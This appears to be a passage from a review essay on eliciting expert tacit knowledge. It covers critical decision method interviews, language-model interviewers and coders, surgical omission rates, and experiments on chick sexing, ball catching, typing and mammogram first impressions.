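Someone who has not seen a cue may not understand it from its name. "Poor color" is a standard phrase on a neonatal ward. A nurse with ten years' experience knows which shade of grey or yellow it refers to, on which part of the body, under which lamp, and how it differs from the baby's color that morning. A student has only the phrase. "Look of the baby" is even vaguer, because it does not specify which feature to look at. Both would count as cues in Militello's tables and as successes for the interview.

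Some cues remain useful when written down. In *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, Hoffman (2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards downtown and counting how many floors of the buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. No official procedure would contain such a rule, but anyone who can count could use it, and so could a camera. The rule is easy to pass on because the forecaster had found an external scale for the thickness of the fog, whereas there is no comparable scale for the look of a baby.

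Supporters of CDM have answers to several of these complaints. They deliberately choose dramatic incidents because experts doing routine work show little for an interviewer to ask about. They can't replace the interview with a think-aloud study because researchers can't schedule emergencies such as tanker fires, and few commanders would agree to narrate their decisions during one. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, adds that laboratory research usually removes the high stakes, time pressure, changing conditions and long experience that make these decisions interesting. According to Klein and MacGregor, experts who read the finished reports were nearly always pleased with their accuracy.

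The argument about scheduling is convincing for fires, but much less so for welding, pottery or feeling a neck for lumps, because people do these every day and a researcher can watch them. The experts' approval is also weak evidence. Their review would reveal where an interviewer had misunderstood them, but a commander who was wrong about his own reasons would approve a report that repeated them.

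The best answer to the "poor color" objection is to pair the words with examples. Klein's group had interviewed paramedics about how they recognized heart attack victims, sometimes before the standard symptoms appeared, and was basing a training videotape on the resulting list of cues. The film-maker can use the interviews to decide what to show, and trainees can then see what the words leave out. Whether they learn more from such material is a separate question. Someone collecting data for an AI system could likewise use interviews to decide which moments to photograph and which labels to ask for.

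In another use that Klein and MacGregor describe, a sponsor was thinking of building an expert system to do the work of a group of data analysts. After reading a few short case studies from the interviews, the sponsor understood the work better and dropped the project.

### Interviews run or coded by language models

A CDM study is slow because researchers have to find the experts, spend two hours with each, and transcribe and code the recordings. Researchers have begun to ask how much of this a language model could do, but so far they have mostly tested models on other kinds of interview, about project reports, software requirements or personal values.

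Roudiere and Lento, in *From Tacit Knowledge to Structured Documents*, built an AI interviewer for their own consulting firm, where staff are required to write a report on each project every three months but usually don't. It used three copies of a small open model, Gemma 3 27B. One asked the questions, another wrote up the answers, and the third scored the draft against a list of requirements and suggested what to ask next. Twelve employees tried it. They answered about 30 questions and took 94 minutes on average, compared with four or five hours previously.

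The twelve interviewees found the questions relevant but sometimes repetitive, and they had to proofread because the system occasionally made things up. In the section on their tasks, seven of them locked the text to force the interviewer to move on. Koh and colleagues found that the written guides didn't cover knowing when to stop probing, so it isn't surprising that the system lacked this skill. The finished reports scored 6.84 out of 10, compared with 6.47 for the best group of reports that staff had written by hand, but the model that wrote the finished reports also graded them. Its scores for the older reports correlated positively with a senior employee's ratings, which is some reassurance, but a model may still score its own writing higher.

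Roudiere and Lento also summarize two experiments from 2025. In one, experts liked being interviewed by a ChatGPT-based chatbot, but its summaries had gaps and some invented content. In the other, a chatbot conducted 33 simulated interviews about software requirements and found roughly 70% of what it was supposed to. *ReqElicitGym* (2026), a test environment for the same task, likewise found that models' interviewing skill was limited and uneven.

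An interview can be pleasant and fluent and still not reveal how a person makes decisions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about moral and personal dilemmas, and a model predicted their answers from the transcripts. No part of the interview reliably made the predictions more accurate than those of a model that knew nothing about the person, or than guessing the majority answer. Follow-up questions adapted to the person did no better than fixed ones. Su and colleagues conclude that participants had described their traits rather than how they decide.

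This is the only one of these studies that checks what people said against what they later chose, though it did not use a CDM interview, and judging moral dilemmas is very different from perceptual skill. A similar check on CDM would be easy to arrange. Researchers could interview a nurse, use the transcript to predict which of fifty babies she will worry about, and test whether the prediction is more accurate than one based on a textbook.

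Coding looks easier to hand over to a model. Wen, Clough and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging large language models for thematic analysis*, compared GPT-4o with human coders on material from a charity and got kappas of 0.61 to 0.65, within the range of Militello's two human coders. *Comparison of human and AI-driven interview data analysis in industrial work context* gave ChatGPT 5 Pro the transcripts of interviews with five workers who had tried a lifting task with a crane. The model reached largely the same main findings as two researchers with more than 20 years' experience each, though it differed from them on some points. Several of the models in these studies are small or now well out of date, so current ones may code better, but better coding can't recover a cue that the expert never mentioned.

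In *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models* (van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach, 2025), ChatGPT took the place of the expert and answered the questions. Johnson (2025), in *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI-assisted CTA, wrongly presents the study as a test of an AI interviewer. ChatGPT was quicker and more orderly than the two human experts, but a model in that role can offer only what it has learned from other people's data, which is little help for finding out what nobody has written down.

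*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) replaces the interview with a language model, which is given examples of an expert's decisions and asked to put the underlying knowledge into words. This avoids relying on the expert's self-knowledge. But it still requires a record of what the expert was responding to, which is hard to obtain for cues like a baby's color or the feel of a lump.

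Other recent papers are proposals. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) describes a design for an interviewer that adjusts to how much the interviewee knows. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (Yuan, 2026), which calls itself a vision paper, sketches systems that would track over long periods what experts sense before they can explain it. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) has the most concrete plan, aimed at preserving the knowledge of retiring engineers in the energy industry. A language model would extract rules and warning signs from transcripts of CTA interviews and think-aloud sessions, and younger staff could then put questions to the system. Cervera hopes for more than 85% accuracy but has no results yet. In the main test, the original expert would rate the system's answers, which would check that they match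 the expert's judgment but not that the judgment is correct.

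## How much experts leave out when they describe a procedure

The transcript of a single interview doesn't show what the expert left out, so researchers need a fuller account to compare it with. Surgical educators have built such accounts because surgeons still teach largely by talking while they operate. They record an expert teaching or describing a procedure, then use CTA to interview several experts about the same procedure. From these interviews they compile a reference list of steps and decisions. The omission rate is the share of items on that list that the recorded expert left out.

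### Two operations

A cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts through a small membrane at the front of the throat so that a patient with a blocked airway can breathe. *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) describes how the researchers made a reference list for the operation. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the equipment, the reasons for and against operating, the steps, and when to choose one course of action over another. Each surgeon corrected a written version of their own interview. The researchers then merged the six versions into a "gold standard" and sent it to all six surgeons for further corrections.

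In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers at the same university filmed three surgeons teaching the operation and scored the lessons against a list of 46 items:

| Type of item | Number on the list | Average share omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The surgeons left out about 28 of the 46 items, or 60%. They mentioned about half of the 27 actions but explained how to do fewer than four of them (13%).

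In the CTA interviews, surgeons who described the operation freely covered 44% of the list on average (20 items). With prompting, they covered 66% (about 31 items). The increase fits the idea that practice makes steps automatic and hard to report, but it doesn't prove it, because an interviewer who keeps asking also gives the surgeon more time and makes it clear that small details are welcome.

The percentages make the evidence look more precise than it is. Three surgeons with five decisions each had 15 chances to omit one, so 73% means 11 omissions. Even if those chances were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from 48% to 89%.

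Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, had earlier studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a flexible camera. They filmed three surgeons, all with a reputation as outstanding teachers, explaining the procedure to residents who were only watching. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An interviewer then went through each film with the surgeon, asking probe questions, and used the answers to compile lists of 26 essential steps and 16 decisions. (The paper gives 14 decisions in its methods section and results table but 16 in its abstract and appendix, and a score of 25% is possible only with 16.) The lessons covered these shares of the lists:

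| | Steps mentioned | Steps with an explanation of how to do them | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Surgeon C mentioned slightly more steps than surgeon B but explained fewer of them. Surgeon A, given the same instructions, explained almost twice as many steps as surgeon C. The surgeons differed so much that an average of the three is weak evidence about surgeons in general.

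### Leaving things out on purpose

A surgeon may omit an item because it isn't worth saying. For example, the colonoscopy list includes getting the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, which a resident might be expected to know already.

Surgeons also adjust what they teach to the learner. In *Utilization of a cognitive task analysis* (2012), a study of keyhole surgery to remove the appendix, experts chose the most important teaching points for residents at two levels. They picked nine steps and six decisions for junior residents, and four steps and 13 decisions for senior residents. The colonoscopy surgeons were teaching second-year residents, so they may have left out some decisions to avoid overloading the residents.

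Sullivan and colleagues anticipated this objection. After the lesson, they asked each surgeon to describe the procedure again in full and add anything they had missed. They report that the surgeons still left out some items on the lists, but the scores in the table come only from the lessons. The cricothyrotomy study provides better evidence, because its surgeons covered about 40% of the list when teaching and 44% when describing the operation freely to an interviewer. Surgeons therefore probably made only a small share of the omissions for the learner's sake.

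*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe a procedure. Ten trauma surgeons described how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged part of the main artery in the thigh. Four spoke from memory, five had visual aids and surgical instruments, and one, chosen at random, had a CTA interview. The surgeons who spoke from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Heavy use of the instruments and visual aids helped surgeons describe the steps more completely, which suggests that experts recall more of a task when they act it out.

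The CTA account was about 70% more complete and accurate than the others. But it came from one surgeon, who may simply have been better at explaining things, as surgeon A was. An eleventh surgeon approved the final CTA version of the procedure. If the researchers also scored the accounts against that version, the CTA account was bound to do well.

### The 70% figure

People who promote CTA often say that experts leave out 70% of what they know. Yates, Feldon and Clark say more carefully, in their course description *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills for research*, that experts leave out about 70% of the decisions they make in a complex task. That is a fair summary of the surgical results. Surgeons omitted 73% of the decisions for cricothyrotomy and nearly 70% for the shunt, and the three colonoscopy surgeons omitted 57%, 75% and 62%. But these figures come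 from no more than 15 surgeons, three procedures and overlapping research teams.

A blog post by MindEdge, a company that offers online courses, cites Clark for the claim that experts can't tell you 70% of what they do. The original figure covered only decisions, and it measured what experts did not mention rather than what they were unable to describe. The cricothyrotomy results contradict both changes. Surgeons omitted 60% of all the items when teaching but only 34% after prompting, so they were able to describe about two-thirds of them.

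(The shunt study adds to the confusion because it contains two figures of about 70%, one for the decisions that surgeons omitted and one for the advantage of the CTA account.)

### A list made of talk

A reference list contains only items that an expert has stated. The omission rate therefore measures knowledge that an expert left out of one description but that somebody stated on another occasion. It can't measure knowledge that nobody can put into words.

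If a cricothyrotomy also depended on 14 differences in feel that no surgeon can describe, the list would still have 46 items. A surgeon who scored 66% on it would have described only about half of the 60 things that mattered. The error could be far worse in a craft. If every potter described the same three steps but none could describe the feel of the clay, the measured omission rate would be zero.

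One decision on the colonoscopy list is "Determine how much you can push without causing harm". The list leaves out how much force is too much, what the resistance feels like and what the doctor would see on the screen. A resident who reads it learns that there is a limit, but not how to tell when they are near it. Sullivan and colleagues also wrote a longer document with options for each decision. A resident could learn from it what to do about resistance, but would still have to recognise when the resistance had become dangerous.

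Campbell and colleagues' checklist for cricothyrotomy specifies a first cut of 1.5 to 2.5 centimetres and an opening spread to between 5 and 10 millimetres. Between those two steps, the surgeon has to confirm the location of the membrane "by touch". Surgeons can state lengths precisely because they share units of measurement, which they lack for touch. An interviewer could at least have asked them to describe what they feel. An anatomy teacher might describe it as "a soft dip between two firm edges", which would help a student with a plastic model, though perhaps not with a badly swollen neck.

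The omission rate also depends on how finely the researcher divides the task. Campbell and colleagues' checklist has 17 steps worth 19 points, while the 2014 list for the same operation has 46 items. A surgeon who says "position the patient" may get full marks for that step on a list with one item for positioning, but only a quarter of the marks on a list with four. In the colonoscopy study, one person conducted the interviews and compiled the lists, so nobody knows whether a second analyst would have divided the procedure the same way or asked about the same things.

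The measured omission rate also depends on how many experts contribute to the list. Suppose each expert mentions a random 44% of everything that could be said. A pooled list from three experts would contain 82% of it, so each expert would appear to cover 53% of the list and omit 47%. With six experts the list would be longer, and each would appear to cover 45% and omit 55%, even though each still mentioned 44% of everything that could be said.

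Dias, Zenati and colleagues made a pooled list of this kind in *Dissecting Cardiac Surgery*. They showed clips of a coronary bypass operation to three surgeons, three anesthesiologists and three perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine. They kept every answer and ended up with 137 items, including 33 decisions and 43 things that can go wrong. They then reported how many of the nine people mentioned each item. All nine, for example, mentioned the decision about when to take the patient off the machine. These counts are more useful than an average omission rate because they show whether experts tend to leave out the same things. An omission rate would also make little sense for this list, since a perfusionist who doesn't mention a surgeon's decision hasn't necessarily forgotten anything.

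### How many experts are enough?

If experts omit different things, a researcher can fill the gaps by interviewing more of them. Let p be the chance that one expert mentions an item, and suppose that each expert's omissions are independent of the others'. The share of items that at least one of n experts mentions is then:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each expert describes 44% of the procedure, as in the unprompted cricothyrotomy interviews, and their omissions are independent, three experts would together cover 1 − 0.56³, or 82%. At 66%, the share after prompting, they would cover 1 − 0.34³, or 96%, so on this reasoning three good interviews are nearly enough.

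But experts probably don't omit things independently. They often learned from the same teachers, and if practice makes steps hard to report, it should do so for the steps they all perform most often. Suppose that half of the items are easy to report, so that each expert has an 80% chance of mentioning them, and half are hard, with a chance of only 8%. Each expert still covers 44% on average, but adding experts now helps much less:

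| | One expert | Three experts | Six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent omissions, all items equally likely | 44% | 82% | 97% |
| Half the items easy to report, half hard | 44% | 61% | 70% |
| Every expert omits the same items | 44% | 44% | 44% |

In the middle case, a researcher would need 28 experts to have a 90% chance of hearing any particular hard item. After three interviews, about 18 of 46 items would still be missing, but a fourth expert would add only one or two, so the researcher might conclude that the list was almost complete and stop much too early.

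Surgical researchers often cite a 1994 study by Chao and Salvendy of how the percentage of procedural knowledge obtained depends on the number of experts. It covered diagnosis, debugging and interpretation tasks. Chao's dissertation, *Development of a methodology for optimizing the elicited knowledge*, tested 24 people on the same three types of task and found that their cognitive abilities significantly affected how much knowledge the researcher obtained. The method also mattered, but only for debugging, where interviewing people or working out rules from examples produced better knowledge than having them think aloud or compare items on a grid. The value of p therefore varies with the person, the task and the method, so the number of experts that is enough for one task may be too few for another.

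Riggle, Wadman and colleagues (2013) provide a more direct test in *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development*. They studied how doctors insert a central venous catheter, a tube placed in a large vein, and cite earlier research suggesting that three or four experts are enough for a task analysis of this procedure. They listed the steps using published guides and an interview with one doctor, then surveyed other doctors. The 13 qualified doctors who completed the survey added no new steps, but their answers supplied most of the decision points. Three more doctors then performed the procedure on a mannequin and made only minor changes to the list.

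Experts almost immediately stopped adding new steps but kept adding new decisions. The survey's design may partly explain this, since it listed the known steps and had experts give possible outcomes and the information needed for each. Even so, an interviewer who stops when experts have no more steps to add may miss some of their decisions.

Recommendations for how many experts to interview vary widely. Sullivan and colleagues interviewed three because research in other fields had suggested two to five. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, published by a European and an American surgical society, says that more than 15 is typical and that researchers can stop when interviews no longer bring new information. Militello, Salwei and colleagues adapted CTA for 102 anesthesiologists, who worked through simulated emergencies, in *Adapting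 Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*. A sample that large would pick up many items that only a few experts mention, but it would be no better than a sample of three at recovering knowledge that none of the experts can put into words.

### The cost of an interview

Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs about 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise. Their own colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours. At the estimated rate, analysing a hundred one-hour procedures would take 3,000 to 3,500 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person. The surgical societies' framework allows three to six months for the cognitive task analysis of one procedure.

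Riggle and colleagues wanted a method that took less time because few doctors have time to spare. Their first interview, including the simulated procedure, took two and a half hours, and the three doctors who checked the list each needed less than half an hour. That is about four hours of scheduled time, not counting the time doctors spent on the surveys or the researchers' own work. The resulting list had 29 steps, at least six more than the published lists, and 39 decision points.

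They saved some of this time by writing for doctors who already know the procedure and want reminders of what to teach. One entry reads "Determine needle angle to use", which is enough for a doctor who knows the angle. A novice would need the angle itself, and so would anyone turning the list into a rubric for an AI system.

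## Laboratory tests of perceptual and motor skill

An omission count covers only knowledge that some expert has stated. Laboratory researchers can also detect knowledge that no expert has stated, because they measure what people do separately from what they say about it. They have found several skills that people describe badly or wrongly. In one case they also found a way to teach novices, in about a minute, a good part of what professionals see.

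### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg farmers want to pick out the male chicks as soon as they hatch, because feeding a bird that will never lay wastes money. A rooster's comb takes a month to appear, so a professional sexer squeezes the chick's vent open and looks for a roughly pinhead-sized bump called the bead. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, and look at each for about half a second.

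In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to find out what sexers see in that half second. Biederman had returned now and then for almost 20 years to a textbook figure of male and female chicks without working out how the sexes differed. Nearly all the other psychologists they asked had also failed.

The researchers visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and interviewed him while he sorted several hundred more. They gave him a copy of the figure and asked him to circle the critical area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they saw for themselves that the bead bulges in males and is flat or hollow in females. They sketched the shapes for Carlson, and he agreed that the shapes distinguished the sexes.

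Some sexers already called males "round" and females "pointy", but a beginner who has only those words doesn't know which folds and lumps in the picture they describe. Carlson identified where to look, and the researchers then worked out which features to look for there.

To test the rule, they showed 18 pictures, nine of each sex, to 36 students and staff who knew nothing about chicks. Half of these novices then spent about a minute reading instructions to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look at the swelling between or just above the ends. The chick was male if the swelling was round like a ball or a watermelon, and female if it was flat or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. The instruction sheet included sketches of each shape. Both groups then judged the pictures again in a different order, without having learned their first scores.

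The novices averaged 60.5% before any instruction, and those who then read the sheet scored 84%. Those who did not read it fell from 59% to 54%, so seeing the pictures a second time did not by itself raise scores. Five professionals with an average of 24 years of full-time work scored 72%.

The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The researchers calculated the share of each group that judged each picture correctly. Across pictures, the correlation between the novices' and professionals' shares was 0.21 before the instruction and 0.82 after it. Random halves of the professional group correlated at 0.57, which implies that about 0.85 is the highest correlation anyone could expect between novices and professionals. With only 18 pictures, the 0.82 is uncertain (a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 0.93), but the increase is clearly large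 for a minute of reading.

Carlson's circles are an example of the knowledge that Stanley and Krakauer say a person can show without describing. But this knowledge was quite easy to put into words once somebody had analysed what was inside the circles. It helped that the cue was simple. A bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, whereas the apparent length or curvature of a line changes with the viewpoint. Biederman and Shiffrar give a similar one-sentence rule for seven Cold War tanks, which lets a reader sort all seven correctly. If the back of the turret is one smooth curve without notches, the tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact.

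### What the novices had not learned

The pictures came from a 1941 article meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, so the results do not show that a minute's reading makes somebody better than a professional. No professional made a mistake on the most common types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores by how often each type occurs among real chicks, the professionals' score rose to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%.

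That is still far below the professionals' accuracy at work, probably because they were looking at photographs. A sexer who is unsure about a live chick varies the pressure so that the bead swells and shrinks, which seems to make its shape easier to see. In one photograph the bead of a female pointed at the camera and looked round, and all five professionals called the chick male. The test therefore left out much of what the professionals do with their hands. The novices had never learned these skills, and had not practised holding a chick or opening the vent.

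The researchers found the rule in the same 18 pictures they used to test it, so the experiment can't show how well the instructions would work on new pictures. They also gave participants both the location and the shapes. Testing one group with only Carlson's circles and another with only the words "round" and "pointy" would have shown how much each contributed.

Professionals also know a great deal that is not on the sheet. They estimated that they needed 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, but 3.3 years, at about a million birds a year, to reach their best. They spent much of that time learning rare "types". One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand. They had good reason to learn them, because one hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, a sexer with 95% accuracy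 would have lost money.

Biederman and Shiffrar think that sexers recognize many of these rare types individually, because the shape of the bead doesn't indicate the sex. Sexers might learn these types much faster from an album of labeled pictures than by waiting for each one to turn up. None of the professionals remembered seeing pictures or simple diagrams in training. They had sorted live chicks, and an expert had checked the results.

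Horsey instead asks why many sexers say they simply "see" the sex. One recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Horsey thinks people can learn cues without noticing, but only if they are already attending to the right place. Farmers handled chicks for thousands of years without learning to sex them because nothing drew their attention to the bead.

The large effect of one minute of instruction fits this explanation well. The rare types are a harder test of it, since nobody has worked out which features sexers use for them. Horsey argues that someone who learns from a book that a wing patch separates two similar birds remains aware of using the patch. He infers that experts' instant judgments must rest on cues they picked up unconsciously. If so, an expert could truthfully tell an interviewer about a good cue from training but actually judge by something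 else.

### Catching a ball

Chick sexers often say they don't know how they judge a chick's sex. People who catch balls are more likely to have an explanation of how they do it, but it is usually wrong.

Suppose somebody throws a ball straight at a catcher's face from the same height. As the catcher watches it, their gaze makes an angle α with the horizontal. If g is the acceleration due to gravity, v is the ball's horizontal speed and t is the time since the throw, then without air resistance:

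tan α = gt / 2v

The tangent of the gaze angle therefore grows at a constant rate, and the angle itself keeps rising, but more and more slowly. It rises even while the ball is falling, because the ball is also getting closer. The angle rises and then drops if the ball will land short, and rises faster and faster if the ball will go overhead. A catcher who runs so that the angle keeps rising at a slowing rate will arrive at the same time as the ball, and films show that people run this way when a ball comes directly towards them.

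Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games how they would know whether to stay put, run forward or run back to catch a ball. Only one, a physics graduate student working from first principles, mentioned the angle of gaze, and he got the rule wrong. Some of the others said they knew from experience. The rest said they used the highest point of the ball's flight, and would stay put if it was halfway between them and the thrower.

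Nobody could catch a ball that way, because catchers start running before the ball reaches its highest point, and they cannot see when it gets there because their gaze keeps rising smoothly. The explanation would suit a spectator watching from the side. It looks like one of the plausible causes that Nisbett and Wilson described.

In a second experiment, the researchers explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change during five different throws. The students scored 28% for a ball caught at eye level and much better for the other four throws, up to 98%. They were just as confident about the eye-level catch as about the others, and people who played for the university or the region did no better than anyone else. Reed and colleagues suspect that even the correct answers came from a wrong theory that the gaze simply follows the ball up and down, which gives the right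 answer for a ball that lands short.

In the last experiment, nine students caught balls while concentrating on their angle of gaze, and immediately afterwards picked one of seven descriptions of how it had changed. A camera recorded the actual angle. The researchers then looked at the catch each student had made closest to eye level. For that catch, only one student had picked "up at a decreasing rate". Six had said that their gaze went up and then stayed constant, and two had said that it dropped sharply at the last moment.

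"Up and then constant" is a reasonable description of a gaze angle that rises ever more slowly to about 35 degrees, though Reed and colleagues argue from earlier experiments that people can detect the later part of the rise. The two people who reported a drop are better evidence of error, since their gaze had been going up. Choosing from a list just after a catch produced somewhat better answers than free description in the second experiment (53% against 28%), so good questioning recovers some of the knowledge, though much less than a camera does.

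A machine can also acquire the skill without verbal instructions. Reed and colleagues describe a simulated neural network that received the angle of gaze and ran forwards or backwards in response. Its designers kept the versions that got closest to the ball and recombined them. After about 50 rounds, the network could catch the ball, using the same rule as people.

### Finding a key

Typing is a simpler case, because anyone can check the answer by looking at the keyboard. Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013) tested typists' knowledge of key locations by free recall, cued recall and recognition in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, and found it incomplete and inaccurate. Vanderbilt University (2013), where Snyder worked, reports that 100 people in one experiment typed 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy. Given 80 seconds to fill in a blank keyboard, they put an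 average of 15 letters in the right place.

The typists got 15 of the 26 letters right, well above the one or so expected from guessing. But when typing, they hit the correct key about six times a second.

On the automatization account, skilled typists once knew the keyboard layout and lost access to that knowledge with practice. To test this, the researchers had 24 skilled typists learn the Dvorak keyboard, which arranges the keys differently. When the typists were reasonably proficient, they could place only 17 letters. They seem never to have consciously memorized most of the layout, even as beginners. Gordon Logan, who supervised the research, remembers that typing classes used to begin with memorizing the keyboard, so people who learned that way might give better reports. An interviewer should therefore ask how an expert learned a skill, as well as how long they have practised it.

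In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), people judged the direction from one keyboard key to another. Those who typed the two letters first were quicker and more accurate than those who only imagined the keyboard. This agrees with the finding that surgeons described a procedure more completely when they had the instruments in front of them.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes say that a mammogram (a breast X-ray) looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it. To test such impressions, researchers show an image too briefly to search. In an early experiment described in *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, experienced radiologists noticed more than 70% of abnormalities in chest X-rays that they saw for a fifth of a second.

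These studies measure accuracy with d′ ("d-prime"), which allows for the fact that some people say "abnormal" more readily than others:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of abnormal images that a person calls abnormal, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal images that they call abnormal. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the person does no better than chance. At a d′ of 1, someone with no bias towards either answer is right about 69% of the time.

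*Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) describes a 2013 experiment by Karla Evans and colleagues in which radiologists reached a d′ of about 0.7 after seeing mammograms for a quarter of a second and about 1 after two seconds. Untrained people did no better than chance. But when radiologists saw an image for half a second and then had to click on the abnormality, they also performed at chance, so they seemed to know that something was wrong without knowing where it was.

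Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, went on to show radiologists one breast at a time. For breasts with a visible abnormality, d′ was 1.16. For the same women's other breast, which had no visible abnormality, it was still 0.59. They then cut the images into patches, each covering about an eighth of a breast. For patches without a lesion, from either breast of a woman with cancer, d′ was only 0.33 to 0.40. If eight such patches gave independent evidence, their combined d′ would be √8 times as large, or roughly 0.9 to 1.1, which is close to what radiologists achieve with a whole breast.

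The researchers also tested some likely explanations. Pairing images of breasts from two different women made the task harder but not impossible, so radiologists don't rely only on asymmetry. Their ratings had almost no correlation with breast density. They did much better when an image kept only its fine detail (0.79) than when it kept only the coarse shapes (0.26), so they probably respond to something in the texture of the tissue that nobody has been able to identify.

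Carrigan and colleagues dispute that radiologists have no idea where an abnormality is. In the earlier experiments, a click just outside the edge of an abnormality counted as a miss. They tested 12 experienced readers with 160 mammograms and found that many of the apparently wrong clicks contained rough information about where the mass was. This weakens the claim that radiologists detect cancer without locating it at all, but it doesn't explain how they get any information from the opposite breast, where there is no mass to locate.

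The effect is reasonably well established. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, found it in mammograms that doctors had reported as normal, taken from women who later developed cancer. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* replicated the effect and found that unlimited viewing time made no dramatic difference. Untrained people performed at chance even with no time limit.

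However, a single radiologist's impressions are not good data. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, showed 39 radiologists the same 160 mammograms twice, at least a month apart, for half a second each time. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when ratings of the same image match perfectly. The correlation between different radiologists was 0.31. Only 13 of the 39 had a correlation of 0.6 or above, the usual minimum for research, between their own first and second ratings, and none reached 0.75.

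Averaging ratings from several readers makes them much more reliable. If one reader's rating has a reliability of r, the average of n readers' ratings has a reliability of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), which is about 0.85 for 13 readers and an r of 0.31. In *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023) averaged 13 readers' first impressions of 4,191 mammograms. They had chosen the readers for doing well in an earlier experiment. They then trained a program to use 130 measurements of brightness and texture to separate the quarter of images with the highest scores from the quarter with the lowest. Given one image from each group, the program would rank them correctly 79% of the time.

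Leaving out the middle half of the images made this easier, and the program predicts radiologists' impressions rather than who has cancer. Even so, part of the impression evidently depends on properties a computer can measure. One of the most useful was the skew in the distribution of grey levels, which a radiologist is unlikely to mention in an interview.

### Whether describing a skill harms it

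Putting a skill into words may also interfere with it, at least for a while. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. In the original experiments, which Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler published in 1990, people watched a video of a bank robbery, and some then described the robber's face. In one experiment, 38% of those who described the face later picked the robber out of a line-up, compared with 64% of those who did something else.

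Many laboratories repeated the experiment for a joint report in 2014 and found the effect again, but its size depended on timing. Describing the face shortly before the line-up lowered correct identifications by 16 percentage points. Describing it straight after the video, with a 20-minute break before the line-up, lowered them by only 4 points.

Melcher and Schooler's 1996 wine study is more relevant to expertise because it compared people with different levels of experience and training. Participants tasted a red wine, described it or did an unrelated task, and then tried to recognize it among others. Describing the wine impaired recognition in regular drinkers with no training, but not in trained experts or people who rarely drank wine. Melcher and Schooler proposed that the regular drinkers could taste more than they could describe, whereas the experts had words for what they tasted.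 If they are right, an interview is more likely to impair the memory of a self-taught potter, who may lack words for what they perceive, than that of a sommelier.

Flegal and Anderson found a similar effect for movement in 2008. Golfers practised a putt, spent five minutes either describing what they had done or doing an unrelated task, and then putted again. The more skilled golfers who had described their putting needed about twice as many attempts to regain their earlier standard as those who had done the unrelated task. Describing their putting did not harm the less skilled golfers' performance.

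Neither the wine study nor the golf study has been replicated on as large a scale as the face study, so the size of their effects is uncertain. The face and wine experiments also tested memory, so their results may not apply to an inspector who has the weld in view while judging it. None of the experiments shows lasting damage to performance. Still, when researchers want both an interview and a recording from the same expert, making the recording first is a simple precaution in case the interview affects performance.

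### What would capture each skill

The experiments suggest that different skills need different records. A sentence is enough for the seven tanks. The common types of chick also need a marked picture to show the learner what the sentence refers to. Researchers need a record of movement for catching, and they currently need thousands of labeled cases for first impressions of a mammogram.

| Skill | What people say about it | What would capture it | What would still be missing |
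|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the seven tanks apart | A rule about the turret | A sentence | Tanks that break the rule |
| Sexing common types of chick | "Round" or "pointy" | A marked picture and a sentence | How to hold the chick and press the vent |
| Sexing rare types of chick | That there are many "types" | Many labeled cases | The features that identify each type |
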